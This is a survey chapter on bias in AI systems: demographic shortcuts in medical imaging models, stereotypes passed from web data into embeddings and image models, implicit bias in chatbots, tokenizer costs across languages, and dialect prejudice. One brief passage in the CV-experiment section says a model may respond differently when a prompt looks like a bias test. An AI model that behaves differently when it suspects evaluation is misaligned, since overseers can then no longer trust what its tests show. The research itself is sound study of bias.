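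A network that can recognize race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston to look for a connection between how strongly a model encodes age, race or sex and how unfair its diagnoses are. They measured encoding by freezing the model's internal features and training a simple classifier to predict each attribute from them. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in how often the model missed disease.

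The gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in identifying X-rays with no abnormality, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting pneumothorax. These correlations can't prove that the encoding caused the gaps, because some other difference between the models might have caused both.

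Yang and colleagues then tried several corrections. Some gave extra weight to groups on which the model performed poorly, and others penalized the network if its features revealed a patient's group. On new X-rays from Boston, the best of these closed the gaps with little loss of AUC. But when the task was identifying normal X-rays, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the true rates.

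The corrections did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and compared fairness there with fairness in Boston for 16 combinations of task and attribute. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. By contrast, models with a higher AUC in Boston consistently had a higher AUC elsewhere.

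A model trained at Stanford to identify normal X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women.

Across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. This is useful for developers who can't test everywhere, but it doesn't suit every disease. Sex, for example, is a real risk factor for breast cancer.

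### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer and more general models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model that checks chest X-rays for many diseases, including some it was not specifically trained to find. In five international collections, the model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps were larger than radiologists'.

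In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) compared several possible shortcuts in breast MRI scans by building each one into the training data. For example, they took every image with a tumour from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and every image without a tumour from 3-tesla scanners. People can't tell 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla images apart by eye.

| Feature tied to the label | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, correlation removed |
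|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75–76% | 77–81% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image upright or upside down | 100% | 52% |

Ethnicity reduced accuracy much less than the scanner or the orientation did, even though it was also perfectly correlated with the label. It may be harder to detect in an MRI slice. Real data sets seldom contain a perfect correlation, so the drop to near-chance accuracy is a worst case, but the correlation in the retinal photographs was nearly perfect.

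Models that read text also have this weakness. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave small open language models hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. Gender has no bearing on the diagnosis of any of them, but changing the one word in the prompt that gave the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. Hypertension had the highest rate. The summary stayed the same, so its pronouns may have contradicted some of the prompts, which could have made the models less consistent than they would be with ordinary records.

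Sakib and colleagues' correction decides whether to adjust a model's answer based on how the model's preference develops from layer to layer. It reduced the figure for hypertension to 38.0%. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they cite earlier work on GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023. In 37% of cases in that work, changing the patient's gender or race affected whether GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first.

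These experiments used stored images and notes, and mostly tested research models. Local testing matters at least as much for systems already on the market. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) warns that international software for detecting tuberculosis and silicosis may work poorly for former miners in southern Africa if their diseases or the local imaging methods differ from those in the training data.

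### What a hospital should measure before use

A hospital should run the model on a representative sample of its own recent patients, using the threshold it intends to use in practice, and have doctors establish the diagnoses independently. AUC alone isn't enough. The network that Zech and colleagues trained only on Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana, not a significant difference. But with the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, it flagged 57% of the patients without pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 91% in Indiana. About half of the flagged patients at Mount Sinai had pneumonia, compared with 1.1% in Indiana, mostly because the disease was much rarer there.

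The hospital should count missed cases and false alarms separately for each disease. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models about seven findings on chest X-rays. Two of the models detected none of 432 collapsed lungs and wrote fluent descriptions of healthy lungs. Their overall accuracy of 52% and 53% was already a warning, since guessing would give 50% on that test. But among ordinary patients, few of whom have a collapsed lung, a model that always answers "no" will look very accurate.

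Results should also be reported separately for each sex, age group, race, scanner, department and stage of treatment, where there are enough cases. If a model finds 16 of 20 untreated collapsed lungs, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. These categories also overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found that distorted breast tissue raised the risk of a missed abnormality on mammograms after accounting for breast density, race and age, while race had no significant association with misses.

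*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checks based on recorded categories miss failures caused by unrecorded differences in the image signal. A hospital can look for some of these differences by training a small network to predict the scanner or department from the image. If the network succeeds, and disease rates differ between scanners or departments, the diagnostic model could be using that information as a shortcut. Swapping markers between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did, can then show whether it does.

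### Why one external test is not enough

A model can pass an external test by using a shortcut that also works at the second hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the hospitals they were trained on. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, some of the model's accuracy at the new hospital comes from that correlation rather than from signs of disease in the lungs.

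Two external tests of the same model may also give different results. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) tested models that detect heart murmurs from sound recordings. Two simple classifiers had AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on the original data. On one outside data set they detected no murmurs, and on the other their AUCs were 0.31 and 0.32, which is worse than guessing. The deep networks had similar scores on the original data but also diverged on the outside data sets.

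Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI, and they recommended continuously monitoring a model's results for each group after it enters use. The groups that matter can also change. During COVID-19, for example, new variants, vaccination and changes in treatment created groups of patients that no test from early 2020 could have included (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, 2026).

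## Societal bias: how stereotypes pass from data to model

Medical models learn their demographic shortcuts from data collected for a single purpose. General-purpose language and image models can also absorb stereotypes from how often words and pictures appear together on the web.

### From word counts to word associations

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance. Suppose a text yields $|D|$ pairs of neighbouring words. If $\#(w,c)$ of them pair the word $w$ with the neighbour $c$, and $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ count all the pairs that contain each one, then

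$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

In a hypothetical text with 1,000,000 pairs, "nurse" appears in 1,000, "she" in 20,000 and "he" in 40,000. By chance alone, "nurse" would appear with "she" 20 times and with "he" 40 times. If the actual counts are 80 and 20, the PMI is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ for "she" and $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for "he".

Word2vec, a method from 2013 for learning word embeddings, never calculates PMI, but its embeddings end up storing it. The method gives each word one embedding as a word, $e_w$, and another as a neighbour, $o_c$. For every real pair in the text, it also makes $k$ false pairs by drawing neighbours at random. Training raises the dot product $e_w \cdot o_c$ for real pairs and lowers it for false ones. With $k = 5$, "nurse" and "she" come up 80 times as a real pair and about 100 times as a false one, and the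 best dot product is the logarithm of that ratio. In general,

$$e_w \cdot o_c \approx \log\frac{\#(w,c)}{k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|} = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

as Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. The result is −0.22 for "she" and −2.30 for "he". Since $\log k$ is the same for every pair, the gap of 2.08 between the two pronouns passes unchanged from the counts to the embeddings.

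Embeddings can only approximate the PMI table, because each usually contains a few hundred numbers, far fewer than there are words in the vocabulary. *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019) found, using artificial data, that word2vec's training method also captures similarity between words that share neighbours, which PMI alone does not. A job title could therefore become associated with women even if it rarely appears near "she", because it appears near the same words as "nurse".

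### The word-embedding association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure people's associations by timing how fast they sort words or pictures with two keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Many are also faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in 2017, replaced reaction times with distances between embeddings. Let $A$ be a set of career words and $B$ a set of family words. The association of a word $t$ with careers rather than family is

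$$s(t,A,B) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(t,a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(t,b)$$

where the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. If $X$ is a set of male names and $Y$ a set of female names, the effect size is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{t \in X \cup Y}\, s(t,A,B)}$$

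For example, if male names average 0.06 and female names average −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across all the names, $d$ is 1.6, out of a maximum of about 2.

Caliskan and colleagues tested embeddings trained on ordinary web text and found known human biases in them, including harmless ones about flowers and insects and harmful ones about race and gender. The exact values of $d$ may be too high, because *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

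### An audit of 200 million pictured people

For years, researchers could measure stereotypes in a model but not in the data behind it, because nobody had labelled the people in web-scale image collections. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides these labels for almost all of one such collection. The researchers used software to draw a box around each person it detected, then dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images. They then trained classifiers to label each person's apparent gender and race, using examples on which three other AI models had mostly agreed.

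About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest unclear or mixed. About 28% showed White people, roughly four times as many as showed Black people, the next largest group. The classifier marked race as unclear in more than half of the boxes.

Girrbach and colleagues next selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief" or "terrorist", and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole collection. Men's share was 57% higher in the crime-related images. The share of people who appeared Black was 51% higher, and the share of people who appeared Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times as large. The shares of people who appeared Latino, Southeast Asian or South Asian were 13% to 20% higher, while the shares of people who appeared White or East Asian were each 22% lower.

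A caption describes a whole image, and the word list includes "prosecution", "arrest" and "battery", so a photo of a prosecutor or an advertisement for a phone battery could count towards these figures even if its caption doesn't describe anyone pictured as a criminal. But a model trained on image–caption pairs learns from these loose associations too.

The researchers also used PMI to find the topics most associated with each group. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and markets and vegetables for Southeast Asian women. White people were associated with generic topics such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which suggests that they are the default kind of person in the collection.

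### How much of the models' bias the counts predict

To see whether models inherit these patterns, Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women among images captioned with it, counting only images that showed people of one gender. They measured the same word's gender association in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, using a formula much like the one for $d$. They also used two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to make 100 pictures for each word, and counted the women in them.

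A straight line fitted to the results had an $R^2$ of 0.57 to 0.71 for CLIP, depending on which photos of men and women were used for the measurement, and about 0.64 for Stable Diffusion. The finding that simple co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in these models is based on these values.

The percentage refers to differences between words. If "sailor" is more strongly associated with men than "homeowner" is in the captions, it usually is in the model too. $R^2$ can't show how biased a model is overall, because it would stay the same if the model's associations for every word shifted equally towards men.

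Several things could account for the remaining 30–40%. Girrbach and colleagues suggest indirect co-occurrence, where a word picks up a gender association from other words it often appears with. The models may also exaggerate patterns in the data. Curved lines fitted only one to three points better than straight ones, so the shape of the relationship explains little. Some of the remainder is probably noise. When a program draws 100 pictures and half show women, the percentage has a standard error of 5 points, and errors in the labels weaken the fit further.

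The researchers did not run the most direct test of cause and effect, which would be to change the data and retrain a model. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

Automatic labels also limit what an audit like this can find. They classify people by appearance, which may not match how they identify, and they leave out non-binary people. When two people checked 648 of the images, their race labels agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier's (0.654 against 0.638, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the body was hidden. If it labels some women in overalls as men, the data will look more stereotyped than they are.

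### Gender and jobs from raw text to finished assistant

A language model goes through more stages of training than CLIP does, and later stages can change what it learned from web text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced the association between gender and occupation through all of these stages. They used OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers also published its training text, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, and their share was highest for "homemaker", at 84.8%.

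They then had three versions of the model write more than three million passages about the same jobs. The base model had only been pre-trained. The second version had also trained on example instructions and answers, and the third had gone through preference training as well. The table gives the average distance from an even split between men and women, in percentage points, so 25 means a 75–25 split in either direction.

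| Occupations | Dolma text | Base model | After instruction training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 32 | 37 | 1 | 18 |
| Construction | 37 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| Cleaning | 2 | 4 | 25 | 33 |
| Healthcare support | 1 | 2 | 25 | 37 |
| **All occupations** | **25** | **35** | **21** | **25** |

The base model closely followed the text but was somewhat more skewed towards men. Later training greatly increased the number of women, and the final model over-represented them in most occupations. On average, the final model was as far from an even split as the raw text, but the imbalance had shifted between occupations. Computing became more even, while cleaning and healthcare support went from nearly even to heavily skewed, almost certainly towards women. Construction remained comparatively male.

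The later training data offer a likely explanation. In the instruction examples, 39% of the gendered words near occupations were female. In the preference data, the gap between male and female words was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones, so rewarding the preferred answers also rewarded mentioning women. However, the base model continued unfinished sentences while the other two models answered questions, which could account for some of the difference.

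### Models that pass direct tests

Most current assistants rarely agree with an openly sexist or racist statement. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on three standard benchmarks and found little or no bias. For instance, when a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

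They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models an indirect test. Each prompt listed words and asked the model to write one of two group names beside each word. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". In another, it assigned five of seven science subjects to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl". Across all eight models, the effect was statistically significant for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

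The second part of the study tested decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then assigned one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. Decisions were less biased than word associations, but again 19 of 21 stereotypes had a significant effect. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word-association prompts, so safety training evidently doesn't teach them to treat the word lists as sensitive.

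Each prompt forced a choice between two groups, so the model couldn't leave the question open as it can on a benchmark. This makes the test artificial, but the results are still informative because a model without the stereotype would assign the words either way about equally often, and the biases would average out over thousands of prompts. Other indirect tests have produced similar results. In *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, Jahara, Dredze and Levy found that subtler social biases emerge during complex logical reasoning, even in models whose safeguards suppress openly biased answers.

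### Longer reasoning for unusual pairings

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of those steps is roughly equivalent to reaction time. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) instructed five models either to always categorize men with career and women with family, or to do the reverse. The model then had to categorize a name such as Steve, and the researchers counted the tokens (words or word fragments) in its reasoning. They did the same for nine other pairs of categories.

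OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. The effect was statistically significant in nine of the ten tests, ranging from 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 had smaller effects in eight tests, and two open models mostly followed the same pattern.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite in all six tests about race and gender, writing about 47 to 67 more tokens when the instruction matched the stereotype. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely cause. Claude discussed whether the task was related to bias far more than the other models did, and 84% of its refusals came under stereotypical instructions, while 85% of o3-mini's came under counter-stereotypical ones. But safety training doesn't fully explain the reversal, because Claude named the Implicit Association Test more often under the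 counter-stereotypical instructions, where it wrote less. Lee and Lai leave the mechanism open.

All five models also reasoned for longer when told to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The extra tokens therefore probably reflect a conflict between an instruction and any familiar association, rather than something specific to people. Longer reasoning does not necessarily produce a worse answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models gave less stereotyped answers on a word-association task when they reasoned first.

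### Animal stories with almost no female characters

Developers have had years to correct what models write about doctors and nurses, but they have probably had less reason to think about talking animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. They collected 23,800 stories about seven kinds of animal and recorded the pronouns. About 1,300 readers of The Pudding, an online data-journalism outlet, had completed the river version earlier. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the female share of characters with a gender.

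| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| **Average of models** | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
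| **People** | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Only 513 of the stories had a female main character, and just over half of those characters were cats. Of 3,400 stories about bears, 8 had a female bear. People were about six times as likely as the models to write a female character, or about five times if the comparison includes only the river stories.

Walsh suggests in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that developers have erased female animals by using neutral wording to avoid gender bias. Finkley and colleagues therefore argue that neutrality can make bias worse.

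Their evidence for the erasure is much stronger than their evidence for this cause. If models replaced "he" and "she" with "it" at the same rate, the female share of gendered characters would not change. The most neutral model, OLMo 3, comes closest to the human figure of 25%, while the least neutral, GPT-5.1, is among the furthest from it. Neutral wording may have replaced "she" at a higher rate than "he" in some models, but testing this would require comparing a model before and after the relevant training. Human-written books are another possible source. Walsh's earlier survey of 300 popular children's books found that most of the common animals were usually male, with wolves and frogs male more than 90% of the time.

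### Why CV experiments disagree

To test for hiring bias, researchers often give a model CVs that are identical except for the name. Their results differ on which groups models favour, partly because they have the models make different kinds of decisions. Suppose a model scores the same CV 7.9 out of 10 under the name Emily and 7.8 under the name Lakisha. If everyone who scores above 7 gets an interview, the experiment will show no bias. But if the model has to choose between the two candidates, it will choose Emily every time.

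Bai and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-4. On 70 yes-or-no decisions about individuals, it treated groups almost equally. But when it had to match two candidates to two jobs, it was more likely to recommend the one with a Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic name for secretary and the one with a White name for executive. The same study found a bias in favour of gay candidates, so its results don't support a general claim that models favour majority groups.

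The choice of model can reverse the result too. Pre-training tends to reproduce the associations in web text, and later training may reduce these associations, sometimes too much. OLMo's base model under-represented women in most jobs, while the preference-trained version over-represented them. Two CV experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about gender, each correct for the model tested. Thaler and colleagues cite work in which newer models had less overt gender bias, and other work in which bias was greater for combinations of gender with race or age.

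If a model declines to compare some candidates, it also leaves a selective set of answers to analyze. A model may respond differently if the prompt looks like a bias test, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning suggests. An employer can't rely on a published result for another model or kind of decision, and would need to test the exact prompt and ranking method it plans to use.

### Do accurate associations justify decisions?

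Some of these associations match real statistics. The researchers who devised the embedding test could accurately predict the percentage of US workers who were women in 50 occupations, using only the distance between the job title and feminine words, according to their summary on the linguistics blog Language Log. One can reasonably argue that a model should reflect such statistics. If it represented half of all nurses as men, it would give wrong answers about the workforce, and those answers might hide the segregation that people want to correct.

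But associations learned from text are often less accurate than this suggests. Thaler and colleagues compared Dolma with US labour statistics and found that the text under-represented women in most occupations. Predictions of women's share of each job can correlate well with the real figures, ranking jobs correctly from most male to most female, and still be too low for nearly all of them. There is also no reason to expect photo captions to match crime rates, since photographers and editors choose which events and people to show. The sex ratio of real bears also can't explain why only eight female bears appeared in 3,400 stories.

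Even an accurate association may be irrelevant to a decision about one person. Suppose a town has 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and 500 of the men and 100 of the women are trained engineers. Being an engineer is then associated with being a man. Suppose also that 80% of the engineers of each sex would do a particular job well. Among applicants whose CVs show that they are engineers, sex doesn't help predict who would do well. A model that ranks the men higher because most engineers are men is relying on an association that is accurate but irrelevant to how well these applicants would do the job.

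The argument for using group statistics is stronger when a difference between groups remains after accounting for the rest of the CV. If 80% of the male engineers would do the job well but only 75% of the female ones, favouring men would make the predictions slightly more accurate. It would also penalize the 75 in every 100 women who are capable for the performance of the other 25. The figures may also be unreliable if they come from managers' ratings or from workplaces that gave women less support. Accuracy on past data can't settle whether to use group statistics, because an employer is deciding how to treat an applicant, and its own past decisions may have helped produce those statistics.

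Some uses of group information can still be acceptable. A doctor who considers a patient's sex when estimating breast cancer risk does so for the patient's benefit. Hiring is different because any harm from the generalization falls on the applicant, and the employer can usually find better evidence by looking at the applicant's work.

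## Linguistic and cultural bias

Most tests for stereotypes use English prompts, and much of the training text is also in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which counts pages instead of sites, puts English at 20%, Chinese at 19%, Spanish at 7.7% and Hindi at 3.8%.

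The figures depend heavily on which pages are counted. Among the million most visited sites, OBDILCI's figures fall to 2.8% for Chinese and 0.75% for Hindi. Common Crawl considers English over-represented in its archive, and in 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to help correct this.

The shortage is much worse for some large languages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report based on Common Crawl's statistics for a 2026 crawl, puts Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages, or about one in 7,900. Gujarati has some 65 million native speakers, 0.8% of the world's population. Amharic, with about 35 million, has one page in 22,000. These shares are approximate because software estimates each page's main language.

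### Why some languages need more tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. Most developers build this list by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible values of a byte. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds that pair to the list as a new token, until the list is full. In English text, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and then "th" and "e" merge into "the".

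A language that is rare in the tokenizer's training sample gets few merges, so its words stay split into small pieces. Some scripts also start at a disadvantage because UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores a plain Latin letter in one byte but a Hindi or Khmer character in three.

Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, compared tokenizers in current use on 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. The premium of a language $\ell$ is

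$$P(\ell) = \frac{\text{tokens in the translation into } \ell}{\text{tokens in the English original}}$$

Tekken, the tokenizer of the French company Mistral, split the English text into 53,975 tokens and the French translation into 70,724, or 1.31 times as many. An average sentence takes 27 tokens in English, 35 in French and about 387 in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia.

| Language | OpenAI | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Tekken |
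|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The large differences within a row show that the premium depends heavily on the tokenizer. Google's Gemma 3 encodes the Khmer sentence in about 65 tokens, while Tekken uses 387. Chinese takes the fewest tokens with the two Chinese tokenizers, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

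A tokenizer with a low premium can still use many tokens, because the premium compares the tokenizer only with itself. Claude's current tokenizer has a French premium of 1.45, but it splits all text into small pieces and used about 122,000 tokens for the French translation, compared with 71,000 for Tekken.

Part of the premium comes from the translations themselves, as the French text has 18% more characters than the English. To isolate the effect of the sample, Serval trained small tokenizers on French and English parliamentary debates and changed only the share of French. The premium fell from about 1.82 with no French in the sample to 1.17 with 25% French. Increasing the share from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. A modest amount of text in a language therefore removes most of its premium, at least when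 only two languages share the token list. Commercial tokenizers have to divide theirs among many languages and programming code.

*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* raised the issue in 2023 as one of economic fairness, because companies charge for their models by the token. According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), findings from 2023 showed that costs varied 2- to 15-fold between languages. Serval's median premiums now range from 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokenizer, but extreme premiums remain.

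A high premium also reduces how much text a model can process at once. With Qwen3's tokenizer, a 128,000-token limit holds only as much Hindi text as 28,000 tokens would hold in English. It is harder to establish whether the extra tokens make answers worse. Serval cites research on 16 African languages in which more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy, but languages with many tokens per word usually also have little training text, so either could be the cause.

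### How much performance falls outside English

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the model's output quality varies by language, slightly among widely written languages and much more beyond them. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through a sequence of languages and back, then scored how much of the original text was preserved. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of languages with plenty of available text and 79.4 on those with little. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, dropped from 79.0 to 27.8.

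Models are quickly getting better at translating some smaller languages. On the hardest translations in *M-GATE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.38 for Fijian and the later Claude Fable 5 scored 0.62. But Fable 5 scored 0.92 for Maltese, so a large gap remains even between two languages with few speakers.

Beyond translation, *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The agents worked on a simulated phone, searching emails or changing calendar entries, first in English and then in ten other languages. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

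| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Part of the gap comes from the test itself, which used machine-translated tasks. For example, one task asked for events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions asked about job titles. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of Claude's gap to real model failures, 35% to bad translation and 10% to grading errors. Five people who checked a sample agreed with these attributions 91% of the time.

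Some of the real failures have a linguistic cause. English marks the difference between "the meeting" and "meetings", whereas Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian often leave it to context, so agents working in these languages sometimes did more than the user asked.

It is tempting to expect larger models to fix this, but Caciolai and colleagues found that the gap grew from 8.1 points in the smallest of four Qwen 3.5 models to 12.7 in the largest. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, explain why this comparison can mislead. A model that solves almost nothing in English has almost nothing to lose in other languages. They propose fitting a line

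$$T = mS$$

where $S$ is a model's success rate on a question in the original language (English on two of their three tests) and $T$ its success rate on the same question in other languages. The slope $m$ is 1 if all of the ability carries over. On a multiple-choice test in 29 languages, Google's smallest Gemma 3 model had a gap of 2.7 points and the largest had a gap of 6.4, but the slope had improved from 0.58 to 0.77.

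In the published averages, the smallest Qwen model solved about 18% of the tasks in English and 10% in the other languages, and the largest solved about 32% and 19%. The score in other languages rose slightly as a share of the English score, from 55% to 60%. Larger models therefore solve more tasks in other languages, but the relative advantage of using English hardly shrinks. Bajpai and colleagues also found that, by this measure, two of their three tests are nearly solved, so those tests can no longer reveal much about the best models.

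### The same content in another dialect

A system can process a dialect accurately and still produce unfavourable judgements of its speakers. Linguists use the matched-guise technique to study such judgements in people. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' character.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique for language models. The researchers showed a model a text in either Standard American English or African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, and asked it about the writer without mentioning race. In African American English, the "be" in "she be working late" marks a habit, so the Standard American English version is "she usually works late". Some pairs of texts, one in each dialect,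 had the same meaning. Others were unrelated tweets, which are more realistic, but their differences in subject matter may also affect the result.

To measure how strongly a model associates a word $x$ with the dialect, they compared the probabilities it gives to that word after each version:

$$q(x) = \text{mean}\,\log\frac{P(x \mid \text{African American English text})}{P(x \mid \text{Standard American English text})}$$

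If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the first version and 0.01 after the second, the score for that pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A score of zero means that dialect makes no difference to the word's probability.

The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "dirty", although the newer ones chose mostly favourable words when the prompt asked about Black people directly. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a mock trial where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. In a second mock trial, for murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used Standard American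 English.

A tweet is not evidence of guilt, so the two rates should have been equal. This makes the trials a clean test of prejudice, although no court decides cases this way and these models are now old.

### German dialects

More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with versions in standard German. The researchers asked ten models which of two writers suited which adjective, then which to recommend for which job, house or workshop. The models saw the passages in half of the experiment and only a label, such as "writes in Alemannic German dialect", in the other half.

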